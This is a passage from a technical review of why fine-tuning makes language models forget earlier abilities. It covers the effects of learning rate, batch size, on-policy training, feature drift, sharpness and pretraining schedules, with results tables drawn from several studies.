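k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ measures how far each step shifts the model's predicted probabilities, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the bound allows some forgetting however small the steps are. As an upper limit, it doesn't prove that large steps must do harm.

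Their second theorem concerns hard tokens, the words or word fragments in the training answers that the model gives a low probability. For a given limit on forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens per example. If worked reasoning contains 25 times as many hard tokens as a bare label, the largest safe step for training on it is a fifth as long.

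### Giving difficult tokens less weight

The same analysis led Lin and colleagues to token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR). It multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model currently gives that token and τ is a temperature that follows the typical loss in the batch. A minimum weight keeps the hardest tokens from dropping out of training.

In ordinary training, each token's gradient pushes up its own score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A hard token with probability 0.01 therefore gets a push about ten times as strong as an easy token with probability 0.9 (0.99 against 0.1). With τ = 1, TALR multiplies these strengths by 0.01 and 0.9 respectively, so the easy token's push becomes about nine times as strong as the hard token's. As the model learns, the hard tokens become more probable and regain weight.

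At the larger learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the medical score from 55.8% to 54.2%. Using the smaller rate without TALR gave a much higher general score, 69.2%, and a medical score of 53.4%. Adding TALR at the smaller rate raised the general score by another 2.5 points and lowered the medical score by 3.3 points.

Fine-tuning with small steps is nearly the opposite of what seems to help networks trained from scratch. Barsbey and colleagues argue that large updates from confident mistakes break a network's reliance on a misleading feature. Such updates are riskier for a pretrained model, because they may disrupt features that are useful elsewhere.

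### Do models forget because the data aren't their own?

A rival explanation is that forgetting depends on where the training data come from. In SFT, the model imitates answers written by a person or another model, so the data are "off-policy". In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just produced. According to Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. recently argued that SFT causes forgetting largely because it is off-policy, and that on-policy training is a key mechanism for learning without forgetting.

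Training a model on its own answers may preserve its earlier abilities better than training it on answers from another source. The model already assigns its own answers a fairly high probability, and those answers change as the model does. Answers from another source can require wording and reasoning that the model would almost never produce. Experiments seemed to support this argument, since reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same task often destroyed them.

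Joshi and colleagues reran several of these experiments and changed only SFT's learning rate and batch size. In one, Qwen2.5-7B learned ToolUse, a task that requires choosing the right software tools and filling in their inputs. The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over three seeds, with earlier ability averaged over six benchmarks:

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | ToolUse | Earlier ability |
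|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| SFT | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| SFT | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |

The gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on ToolUse but preserved 9.27 points more of the earlier ability. ToolUse has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A researcher who chose settings by ToolUse accuracy alone would have accepted nearly all the forgetting to get one more answer right.

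They also revisited four experiments by Chen and colleagues that compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. The new tasks were MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five other tests, in percentage points:

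| Model and new task | SFT, higher rate | SFT, lower rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Both SFT columns used training answers from the same off-policy data, but the catastrophic losses in the first column mostly disappeared when the settings changed. Off-policy data alone therefore can't have caused those losses.

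GRPO still has an advantage in some rows. Compared with the gentler SFT run, it learned more and forgot less on MMLU with the 1B model, and it learned more with similar forgetting on IFEval with the 8B model. Joshi and colleagues picked the SFT settings for their retention but took GRPO's from the earlier work, so further tuning might widen GRPO's lead. But in every row except the first, the GRPO runs included a penalty for moving away from the original model, so some of their retention may come from this penalty rather than from who wrote the answers.

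The on-policy account therefore overstates what retention requires, but the source of the data could still matter. Lin and colleagues' second theorem suggests that if answers written by people contain more hard tokens than the model's own, training on them would lower the largest safe learning rate without making forgetting inevitable.

### Choosing settings by gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method designed to reduce forgetting. SDFT uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher has the example answer in its prompt, and the student generates an answer without it. At each point in the student's answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights move slowly towards the student's.

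They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ToolUse, on chemistry questions and on questions from the Multistate Bar Examination, a test for American lawyers. To measure retention they used nine categories:

- programming
- following instructions
- factual accuracy
- general knowledge
- common sense
- working out what a pronoun refers to
- mathematics
- resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training
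- refusal of harmful requests

For each method and task, they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, always with two passes through the data. They then chose the settings that maximised

gain on the new task + average change in earlier ability

on validation data. (ToolUse was an exception, because its 97 questions had to serve for both selection and testing.) The table shows the results in percentage points. The last two columns give the largest gain each method achieved when its average loss on the validation data had to stay within 2 or 3 points:

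| Task | Method | Gain | Loss of earlier ability | Best gain, loss up to 2 | Best gain, loss up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| ToolUse | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| ToolUse | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

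On chemistry and ToolUse, well-tuned SFT is about as good as SDFT. Choosing the chemistry settings by new-task accuracy alone would have increased SFT's gain on the new task by 2.2 points and its forgetting by 7.1 points. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot about half as much. Many of the bar exam's test questions reword training questions, so the gains there reflect both recall and legal reasoning.

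SDFT is also less sensitive to its settings than SFT. As the learning rate rises, SFT goes from mild to catastrophic forgetting over a narrower range, and beyond that point it tends to forget more than SDFT, especially on ToolUse and the bar exam. But some learning rates that teach the task well still cause harmful forgetting with SDFT, so it needs the same kind of tuning. SDFT training also takes about 1.9 times as much compute, because the student has to write answers.

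Some categories changed much more than the nine-category average. After chemistry training at the selected settings, SFT's average loss was 1.4 points, but instruction following fell by 9 points and programming improved by nearly 6. Resistance to jailbreaks fell from 21.5% to 18.0% with SFT and to 13.4% with SDFT. A 9-point loss in one category lowers the average by only one point, so someone who cares mainly about safety behaviour would want a different formula.

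At the highest learning rate, scores fell by roughly 20 to 49 points on tests with free-form answers, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. A model that still picks the right option but can't write a usable answer may have kept the knowledge but stopped expressing it properly. Testing the same mathematics problems in both formats could help check this.

Measuring nine abilities for every combination of settings takes a lot of compute, but Joshi and colleagues found that measuring only three (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led them to choose the same settings as measuring all nine, for all three tasks. A simple search began with the smallest batch and lowered the learning rate whenever the loss exceeded 2 points. It needed four SFT runs per task instead of 21, found the best settings for chemistry and ToolUse, and came within 2.7 points of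 the best combined score on the bar exam.

### Is it really the learning rate?

In the ToolUse comparison, the gentler run had both a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, so either could have protected the earlier abilities. The wider sweep points to the learning rate, because forgetting grew as the rate rose. Below the rate at which forgetting became catastrophic, models trained with a batch size of 16 learned the new task about as well as those trained with larger batches, or better, without extra forgetting. Joshi and colleagues attribute the better learning to the fact that small batches allow more updates in two passes through the data. Above that rate, the effect of batch size varied between tasks.

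Those extra updates also make it unlikely that the gentler runs forgot less just because their weights couldn't move as far. With AdamW, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate per step. On ToolUse, two passes take about 506 steps at the gentler run's batch size of 16 and 126 at the other run's 64. Ignoring the schedule, which was the same for both, a weight could move a total of about 0.005 in the gentler run and 0.006 in the other. In the MMLU experiment with the 8B model, the gentler run took eight times as many steps, each a fifth as large, so its weights could move 1.6 times as far. Yet it forgot nothing on average, while the other run lost 33 points.

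Noisier steps cancel each other more, so these figures don't give the distance between the starting and final weights. But Joshi and colleagues tracked that distance with three measures and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. The forgetting wasn't visible in the training loss either. Runs whose weights have moved equally far could still differ in feature drift, the change in the model's internal representations.

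Training for less time isn't a substitute for a smaller learning rate. Joshi and colleagues found that catastrophic forgetting began early in training, and they conclude that fewer passes over the data wouldn't have prevented it. Lin and colleagues' models trained at the larger rate also lost much of their general ability, even though each was taken from the checkpoint that did best on the medical task. Monitoring general ability as well might have led to stopping sooner.

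In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of the learning rate itself. They pretrained very small language models, with 6 million parameters, to a fixed loss on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates until they all reached the same Spanish loss. The models trained at lower rates forgot less English, even though they had learned just as much Spanish.

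The benefit levelled off as the learning rate fell. Once the steps were small enough, training followed nearly the same path at every rate, so halving the rate only doubled the number of steps. Some forgetting remained, which the first term in Lin and colleagues' bound allows. Such tiny models may not behave like a 7-billion-parameter assistant, but no comparison of larger models is as well matched as this one.

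### When small steps don't teach the task

The tradeoff is clearest on the bar exam, where SFT gained at most 7.3 points if it could lose no more than 3 points of earlier ability, and at most 23.3 if it could lose up to 9.9. In that range, lowering the learning rate preserved earlier ability mostly because the model learned less.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* describes a similar trade-off for Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain. The 2026 paper compared the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's answers with the original model's, so a model that had learned nothing would score 50%. Ordinary SFT scored 89.0% but lost an average of 14.3 points across four general benchmarks. A small learning rate cut that loss to 0.7 points but scored only 77.5%, giving up nearly a third of the improvement. DFT, another method in the comparison, did better than the small rate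 on both measures, scoring 80.0% and gaining 2.4 points on the general benchmarks.

A small learning rate needs more steps to get equally far, so more training might close such gaps. Joshi and colleagues tried three passes through the data at low rates instead of two. The chemistry score improved slightly, with little change in retention, but it stayed below what higher rates achieved in two passes. Three passes may have been too few, because the third adds only 50% more steps. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, a rate five times smaller could need about five times as many steps to reach the same loss.

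A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning can be far too small for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In Lin and colleagues' medical experiment, LoRA averaged 18.1% at a learning rate of 0.000001, while full fine-tuning reached 53.4%. Raising the rate fivefold brought LoRA to only 26.6%. Comparing the two methods at one learning rate therefore shows little about how much either has to forget to learn.

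When a task does need large steps, replay can reduce forgetting. Marek and colleagues had the model generate text before fine-tuning, then mixed that text into the new training data. This allowed fast training at a high learning rate without much forgetting. They prompted instruction-tuned models with only the start-of-text marker, which was enough to make them write something like their pretraining data. In an experiment that taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, penalising changes to the model's predictions on such text removed almost all the forgetting.

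Replay partly supports the on-policy argument, since training on text the model generated protects its existing abilities. But the model needed that text only to keep those abilities, and it still learned the new skill from examples written by people.

Replay and a small learning rate can't help much when the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained one of their 6-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of text, about 17,000 per parameter, before teaching it Spanish. Models trained this heavily learned Spanish but forgot a lot of English when the penalty for changing their earlier predictions was weak. A strong penalty preserved their English, but they then failed to reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

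## Why do large fine-tuning steps overwrite pretrained features, and does the pretraining schedule matter?

Large fine-tuning steps seem to damage earlier abilities because they change a model's internal features more than small steps do for the same progress on the new task. The pretraining schedule probably matters too. Models whose learning rate stayed high until the end of pretraining tend to do better after fine-tuning than models whose rate decayed, although the gains are often small and the reason is uncertain.

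### Damage from a new output layer

To fine-tune an image classifier on new classes, researchers normally replace its last layer with a new one that has random weights. They can then train the whole network (full fine-tuning) or only the new layer (linear probing), which leaves the features beneath it unchanged. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that full fine-tuning is usually more accurate than linear probing on test images similar to the training data, but less accurate on images that differ a lot from it.

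Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the randomly initialised layer. Its errors are large at first and produce large gradients, which change the features to compensate for a layer that only needs more training. But the features change only for the kinds of input in the fine-tuning data. They call this feature distortion.

A model with three weights shows how it works. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is perfect. The new layer multiplies this feature by v, which should be 1 but starts at 0.1. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is 0. Training on half the squared error gives:

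| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output for x₁ alone | Output for x₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning, tiny steps | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning, η = 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

(Both inputs equal 1 when present, so the correct output is always 1. With tiny steps, v² − b₁² stays constant during training, which determines where the weights end up.)

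Full fine-tuning splits the correction between v and b₁, so v stops short of 1. This error can't show up in the training data because it affects only x₂.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the new layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the second stage would start with no error, so nothing would change. They compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts, such as from sketches to photographs and from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe. The table shows average accuracy (%):

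| Method | Ordinary test images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The remedy raised accuracy on shifted images by nearly 10 points on average. The gain was largest on DomainNet, at 25 points, and averaged about 8 points over the other nine shifts.

A smaller learning rate would not have prevented the distortion. The theory assumes infinitely small steps, so it predicts distortion at any learning rate, and in the three-weight example the larger steps did slightly less harm. Kumar and colleagues tried several learning rates. Even when they used the shifted test images to choose the rate and the stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

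Their measurements of the features only partly support the theory. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but the shifted images' features moved almost 90% as far, whereas in the linear theory features outside the training data don't change at all. When the new layer was trained first, both distances fell to about 6% of these values.

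Language models normally keep their pretrained output layer during supervised fine-tuning, so a randomly initialised one can't be the main reason that large steps make them forget.

### Feature drift at equal training loss

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for a cause that does depend on step size. They fine-tuned four language models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred replies from Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. After 20 warmup steps, each run kept a constant learning rate until its loss on held-out conversations stopped improving, for at most 30,000 steps.

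General ability was measured as the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. Three contain science questions, and the others test physical common sense, choosing how a passage continues, and working out what a pronoun refers to. All the models lost some of this ability. At the same training loss, those fine-tuned at higher learning rates scored lower.

Rofin and colleagues compared learning rates at matched training loss, but they didn't match the quality of the new replies, so they say they can't recommend a balance between learning and forgetting. They also tested the fine-tuned models with chat formatting and the original models without it, which may explain some of the drop from the original score. When they used Tülu 3, another instruction dataset, the scores fell early and then barely changed as the training loss went down.

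To find out what the larger steps had changed, they compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. At each layer, a language model represents every word fragment as a long vector. Rofin and colleagues found the k directions in which these vectors vary most in the original model, then did the same for the fine-tuned model. Each set of directions spans a subspace, such as a plane when k = 2. The mean principal angle (MPA) is the average tilt between the two subspaces:

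MPA = (1/k) Σ arccos(σᵢ)

Here σ₁ to σₖ are the singular values of Q_base Q_FTᵀ, and the rows of Q_base and Q_FT are the two models' unit-length main directions. For example, if the original subspace is a plane and fine-tuning tilts it by 30 degrees about a line in that plane, the two planes still share the line's direction. The angles are therefore 0 and 30 degrees, and the MPA is their mean, 15 degrees or 0.26 radians.

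An MPA of zero means the two subspaces coincide, but the model may still have rearranged its features within them. Rofin and colleagues therefore checked the measure in Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many separate features. The change in those features correlated almost perfectly with the MPA.

Higher learning rates produced larger angles at equal training loss. Most of this difference appeared early in training, when the losses were still similar. So the low-rate runs behaved more like networks in the lazy regime, fitting the new data with smaller changes to their features.

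### Why longer steps cause more drift

Rofin and colleagues explain the extra drift by what happens within a single step. For each of the first 100 updates, they measured the loss and the MPA at several points between the old weights and the new ones. On average, the MPA grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. As a step gets longer, each further bit of movement therefore reduces the loss less but adds about as much drift.

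Suppose a step of length α causes drift α and reduces the loss by α − α²/2:

| Step length α | Loss reduction | Drift per unit of loss reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 4.00 |

A model that takes steps of 0.5 drifts about 27% more than one that takes steps of 0.1 for the same total reduction in loss. A step of 1.5 reduces the loss no more than a step of 0.5, but causes three times the drift.

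The same calculation shows why sharpness should matter. If the loss has curvature λ along the step, the reduction is α − λα²/2, and the drift per unit of reduction is

1/(1 − λα/2)

Only the product λα matters, so doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the step. As λα approaches the stability limit of 2, the drift per unit of progress grows without bound. As the steps shrink, this ratio falls to 1 but no further. This fits Marek and colleagues' finding that lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting only up to a point.

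Rofin and colleagues tested the role of sharpness by fine-tuning different OLMo pretraining checkpoints at the same learning rate. Later checkpoints were sharper, and fine-tuning steps from them more often overshot the point of lowest loss. Their MPA also rose faster with distance, which the formula doesn't account for.

This explanation accounts for the damage from each step better than for the final result, because it adds up the drift from successive steps even though changes in opposite directions partly cancel.

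### What happens to features that fine-tuning doesn't use

Rofin and colleagues ran a simpler test on a diagonal linear network, in which the effective weight on each input is the product of two parameters, u and v. Of the network's 100 inputs, the pretrained model used roughly inputs 23 to 66 and the fine-tuning task depended on inputs 0 to 45, so about 20 inputs mattered only to the pretrained model. There were fewer training examples than inputs, so many sets of weights could fit the new task exactly.

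Fine-tuning used minibatch SGD and continued until the training loss was almost zero. Large steps erased much of what the network had stored in the weights used only in pretraining. With small steps, the network fitted the new task equally well, but those weights stayed closer to their pretrained values.

Gradient noise can explain how training erases a feature that the new task doesn't need, through the shrinkage that Andriushchenko and colleagues proposed for networks trained from scratch. Take an input whose two weights, u and v, are equal, and suppose that minibatches alternately push them up and down with equal force. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so each push multiplies both by 1 + η or 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. One push in each direction therefore multiplies the product uv by (1 − η²)². At η = 0.1, 100 steps leave 37% of uv. At η = 0.01, 1,000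 steps cover the same training time (learning rate times number of steps) and leave 90%.

Features that the training data don't need are mostly clutter in a new network, but in a pretrained model they may support other abilities.

A diagonal network stores each feature separately, but a language model's features share weights, so forgetting may work differently in a language model.

### When more pretraining makes a model worse

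Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reported that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, even though it improves the model before fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They took pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, choosing the learning rate that gave the best replies.

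Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it saw more text. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the replies. It also did about 2% worse on general tests such as science questions. Overall, it performed only as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues didn't find this deterioration in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still be susceptible, because the 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate somewhere above 2,300 tokens per parameter and the larger one had seen only about 430. If the onset depends on this ratio, the larger model would need around 16 trillion tokens to reach it, slightly more than the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama-3-8B.

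To study the cause, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the gains from more pretraining.

Their theory, which uses a two-layer linear network, suggests that the model has more features that noise can damage. During pretraining, the network learns strong features first and weak ones later. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ², but noise in the weights then adds cσ, where c depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. With c = 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 reduces the loss by 4, and noise adds back 1. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 reduces the loss by only 0.04, and noise adds 0.1, so the noisy network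 would have a lower loss without that feature.

### Does learning-rate decay make models more fragile?

Rofin and colleagues attribute the overwriting of pretrained features more to the pretraining schedule than to the amount of text. Training at the edge of stability keeps sharpness near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so lowering the rate during pretraining should allow the model to become sharper. Fine-tuning a sharper model at a given rate then starts closer to the stability limit, where each unit of progress causes more drift.

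They tested this on checkpoints saved while pretraining five language models. Calculating the exact sharpness of such large models would take too much computation, so they estimated it by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. In a 14-million-parameter model, where they could calculate both, the estimate closely followed the largest curvature.

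The estimated sharpness rose during pretraining in all five models. Two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, after which the rate was decayed. Their sharpness was flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps at fixed learning rates, forgetting and feature drift also rose sharply from the point in pretraining where the decay began.

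The timing is suggestive, but developers often switch to more carefully chosen training data late in pretraining, which could also change how a model responds to fine-tuning. To test the effect of the learning rate directly, Rofin and colleagues resumed pretraining SmolLM3 from a checkpoint for 2,000 steps, either keeping the rate constant or reducing it to zero over the last 1,000. Sharpness followed almost the same course in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their different training data disturbed it, and acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

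Learning rate decay can't be the whole explanation. The learning rate fell to zero in every run of Springer and colleagues' small models, yet the models with more pretraining were still more fragile, and their linear theory doesn't involve decay. SmolLM3's steady behaviour while its learning rate was constant suggests that the number of tokens isn't the whole explanation either. One possibility is that the learning rate limits how sharp a model can get, and longer training brings it closer to that limit.

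The theoretical link between learning rate and sharpness is also weaker for language models than for the networks that Cohen and colleagues studied. The 2/η limit on sharpness applies to full-batch gradient descent, while language models normally train on minibatches with an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW. Adam divides each step by the gradient's typical size, so the same learning rate can give very different sharpness limits. At a learning rate of 0.0003, ignoring momentum, a typical gradient of 0.001 gives an effective rate of 0.3 and a limit of about 6.7, while a typical gradient of 0.0001 gives an effective rate of 3 and a limit of about 0.67. Rofin and colleagues say there is no definitive proof that language models train at the edge of stability, though several studies have found that sharpness rises as the learning rate falls.

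### Pretraining without decay

If learning rate decay makes a model more fragile, pretraining without it should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters using several learning rate schedules. One held the rate constant after warmup, and the others reduced it to a tenth of its peak or to zero. They then fine-tuned each model on Tülu 3 at a wide range of learning rates and kept each model's best result.

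Some models also went through mid-training, an extra stage on more carefully chosen data before fine-tuning. The table shows how many points the constant schedule scored above or below the best decaying schedule, averaged over several tests:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
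| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant schedule was worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards in all six cases. Some of the gains are small, and one, of 0.3 points, is less than the spread among the decaying schedules. But the constant schedule would be unlikely to do best after fine-tuning every time if the schedule made no difference.

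The clearest comparison is between two 8B models that had the same constant-rate pretraining and differed only in whether the learning rate decayed during mid-training. The model without decay was 2.1 points worse before fine-tuning but 2.5 points better afterwards.

These scores measure how well the final models performed, not how much they forgot. After ordinary pretraining, for example, the tests covered instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge, so a model could score higher by keeping more of its knowledge or by learning the new skills better.

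Yano and colleagues attribute the gains to flatness. They measured sharpness as the average curvature across all the weights and found it 2 to 3 times as high in models with decay as in those without. Across the schedules for the 1B model, the correlation between sharpness and the score after fine-tuning was −0.71. With only seven schedules, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

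The undecayed model may also improve partly because fine-tuning at a much lower learning rate removes some of the noise left in its weights, as decay would have done. This effect would not depend on the model's sharpness.

### Making the pretrained model flatter

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests the role of sharpness more directly by pretraining some models with SAM, which seeks flat solutions. The models had 20, 60 or 150 million parameters. After fine-tuning them at many learning rates, the researchers compared how much each had forgotten at the same loss on the new task.

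In the main comparison, 60-million-parameter models trained first on 192 billion tokens of text and then on code. When they reached the same loss on code, loss on the original text had risen by about 0.5 for models pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 for models pretrained with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so their advantage didn't come simply from learning less during pretraining.

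Changing the learning rate during pretraining had a similar effect. Raising the peak rate reduced later forgetting, even when it went past the value that gave the best pretrained model. Shortening the decay phase helped too. Decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest period tried, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

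Forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how sharply the original loss curves in that direction. For small changes,

increase in the original loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

Both SAM and higher peak rates reduced this curvature. The distance may depend on the fine-tuning rate. It was roughly proportional to that rate in Springer and colleagues' 30-million-parameter models, so by this formula, doubling the rate would roughly quadruple forgetting. But Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in distance between 7-billion-parameter models that forgot a great deal and those that didn't.

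The formula is least accurate where forgetting is worst. In the SAM study, it usually overestimated the damage, and the error grew as the fine-tuning learning rate rose. Springer and colleagues instead found that large changes did substantially more damage than curvature predicted, and concluded that rising sharpness isn't enough to explain fragility. The two results come from different models and tasks, but both suggest that curvature at the starting point does not reliably predict the effects of large changes.

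Using SAM only during the decay phase gave much of the benefit and avoided most of the extra computation. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested this on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. After another 50 billion tokens with SAM, the model scored 42.9 on general tests, against 43.2 with the usual method. It then forgot 31% less when fine-tuned on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less on another and 35% less on Tülu 3. The paper claims in one place that forgetting also improved with a fourth dataset, on music, but its conclusion says it did not.

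### Could a lower fine-tuning rate do the same job?

The formula for drift depends on curvature and step length only through their product. If pretraining triples the curvature, cutting the fine-tuning learning rate to a third should therefore cancel the effect, though fine-tuning would then take about three times as many steps. Rofin and colleagues compared SmolLM3 checkpoints using fixed rates and a fixed number of steps, so we can't tell from their results whether this works.

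Springer and colleagues chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each of their small models, judging by performance on the new task. With longer pretraining, loss on the original text still eventually worsened on four of the six tasks they report, and performance on the new task worsened on two. On one task, neither got worse. They conclude that the outcome depends on whether the best fine-tuning rate falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer. A rate below the best one could delay the damage to earlier abilities, but the model would learn less of the new task.

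Flatter models also kept their advantage when researchers tried many fine-tuning rates, both in the SAM experiments and in Yano and colleagues' work. But each run in the small-model SAM experiments ended after one pass through the data or 10 million tokens, whichever came first, so a sharp model may not have had time to learn the task at the lowest rates. A fairer test would train both models at low rates until they reached the same loss, as Marek and colleagues did with their Spanish models. If the sharp model then forgot no more than the flat one, learning-rate decay would slow fine-tuning without making the model forget more.

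## Does the learning rate affect how far a newly learned skill transfers?

The learning rate affects transfer, but often only because a model trained at a low rate has learned less of the new skill by the time researchers test it. In one study, a language model trained on a single pass through a set of maths problems. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it was worse at programming and general knowledge afterwards than at 0.00005, and worse than before training. A second pass at the lower rate closed some of the gaps. An experiment with robots suggests that too high a rate can also reduce performance on new tasks.

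The learning rate can affect transfer and retention differently. A model that learns nothing keeps all its earlier abilities but has no new skill to transfer. For the same reason, a low learning rate, which usually protects earlier abilities, can leave the new skill only partly learned.

Most tests outside the fine-tuning data measure the combined effect of transfer and forgetting. Suppose that fully learning a skill would add 10 points to a test in another subject, and that forgetting lowers the score by 5 points at a high learning rate and 1 point at a low one. If the high-rate model has learned 80% of the skill, its score rises by 3 points. If the low-rate model has learned 30%, its score rises by 2. But if the low-rate model trained until it had also learned 80%, without forgetting any more, its score would rise by 7.

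### One pass through the data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that stopping SFT too early produced some of the evidence for the popular view that SFT makes language models memorise while reinforcement learning makes them generalise. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on 20,480 maths problems. Another model had written long reasoning and a solution for each problem, and they kept only solutions with the right answer.

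The table shows scores (%) before training and after one or two passes. The first two tests are in mathematics, the next three test reasoning in other subjects, and the last three test more general behaviour:

| Test | Before | η = 0.00005, one pass | η = 0.00001, one pass | η = 0.00001, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 14.7 | 44.3 | 28.7 | 39.0 |
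| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 42.2 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 41.8 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 40.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 69.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 54.3 | 40.5 | 41.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 54.7 | 76.0 | 59.8 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA (helpfulness) | 94.4 | 79.3 | 61.6 | 63.6 |

After one pass, the model trained at the lower rate scored worse on every test. It also lost more of its existing ability to follow instructions, which fell by 24 points at the lower rate and 10 at the higher one, even though lower rates usually preserve existing skills better.

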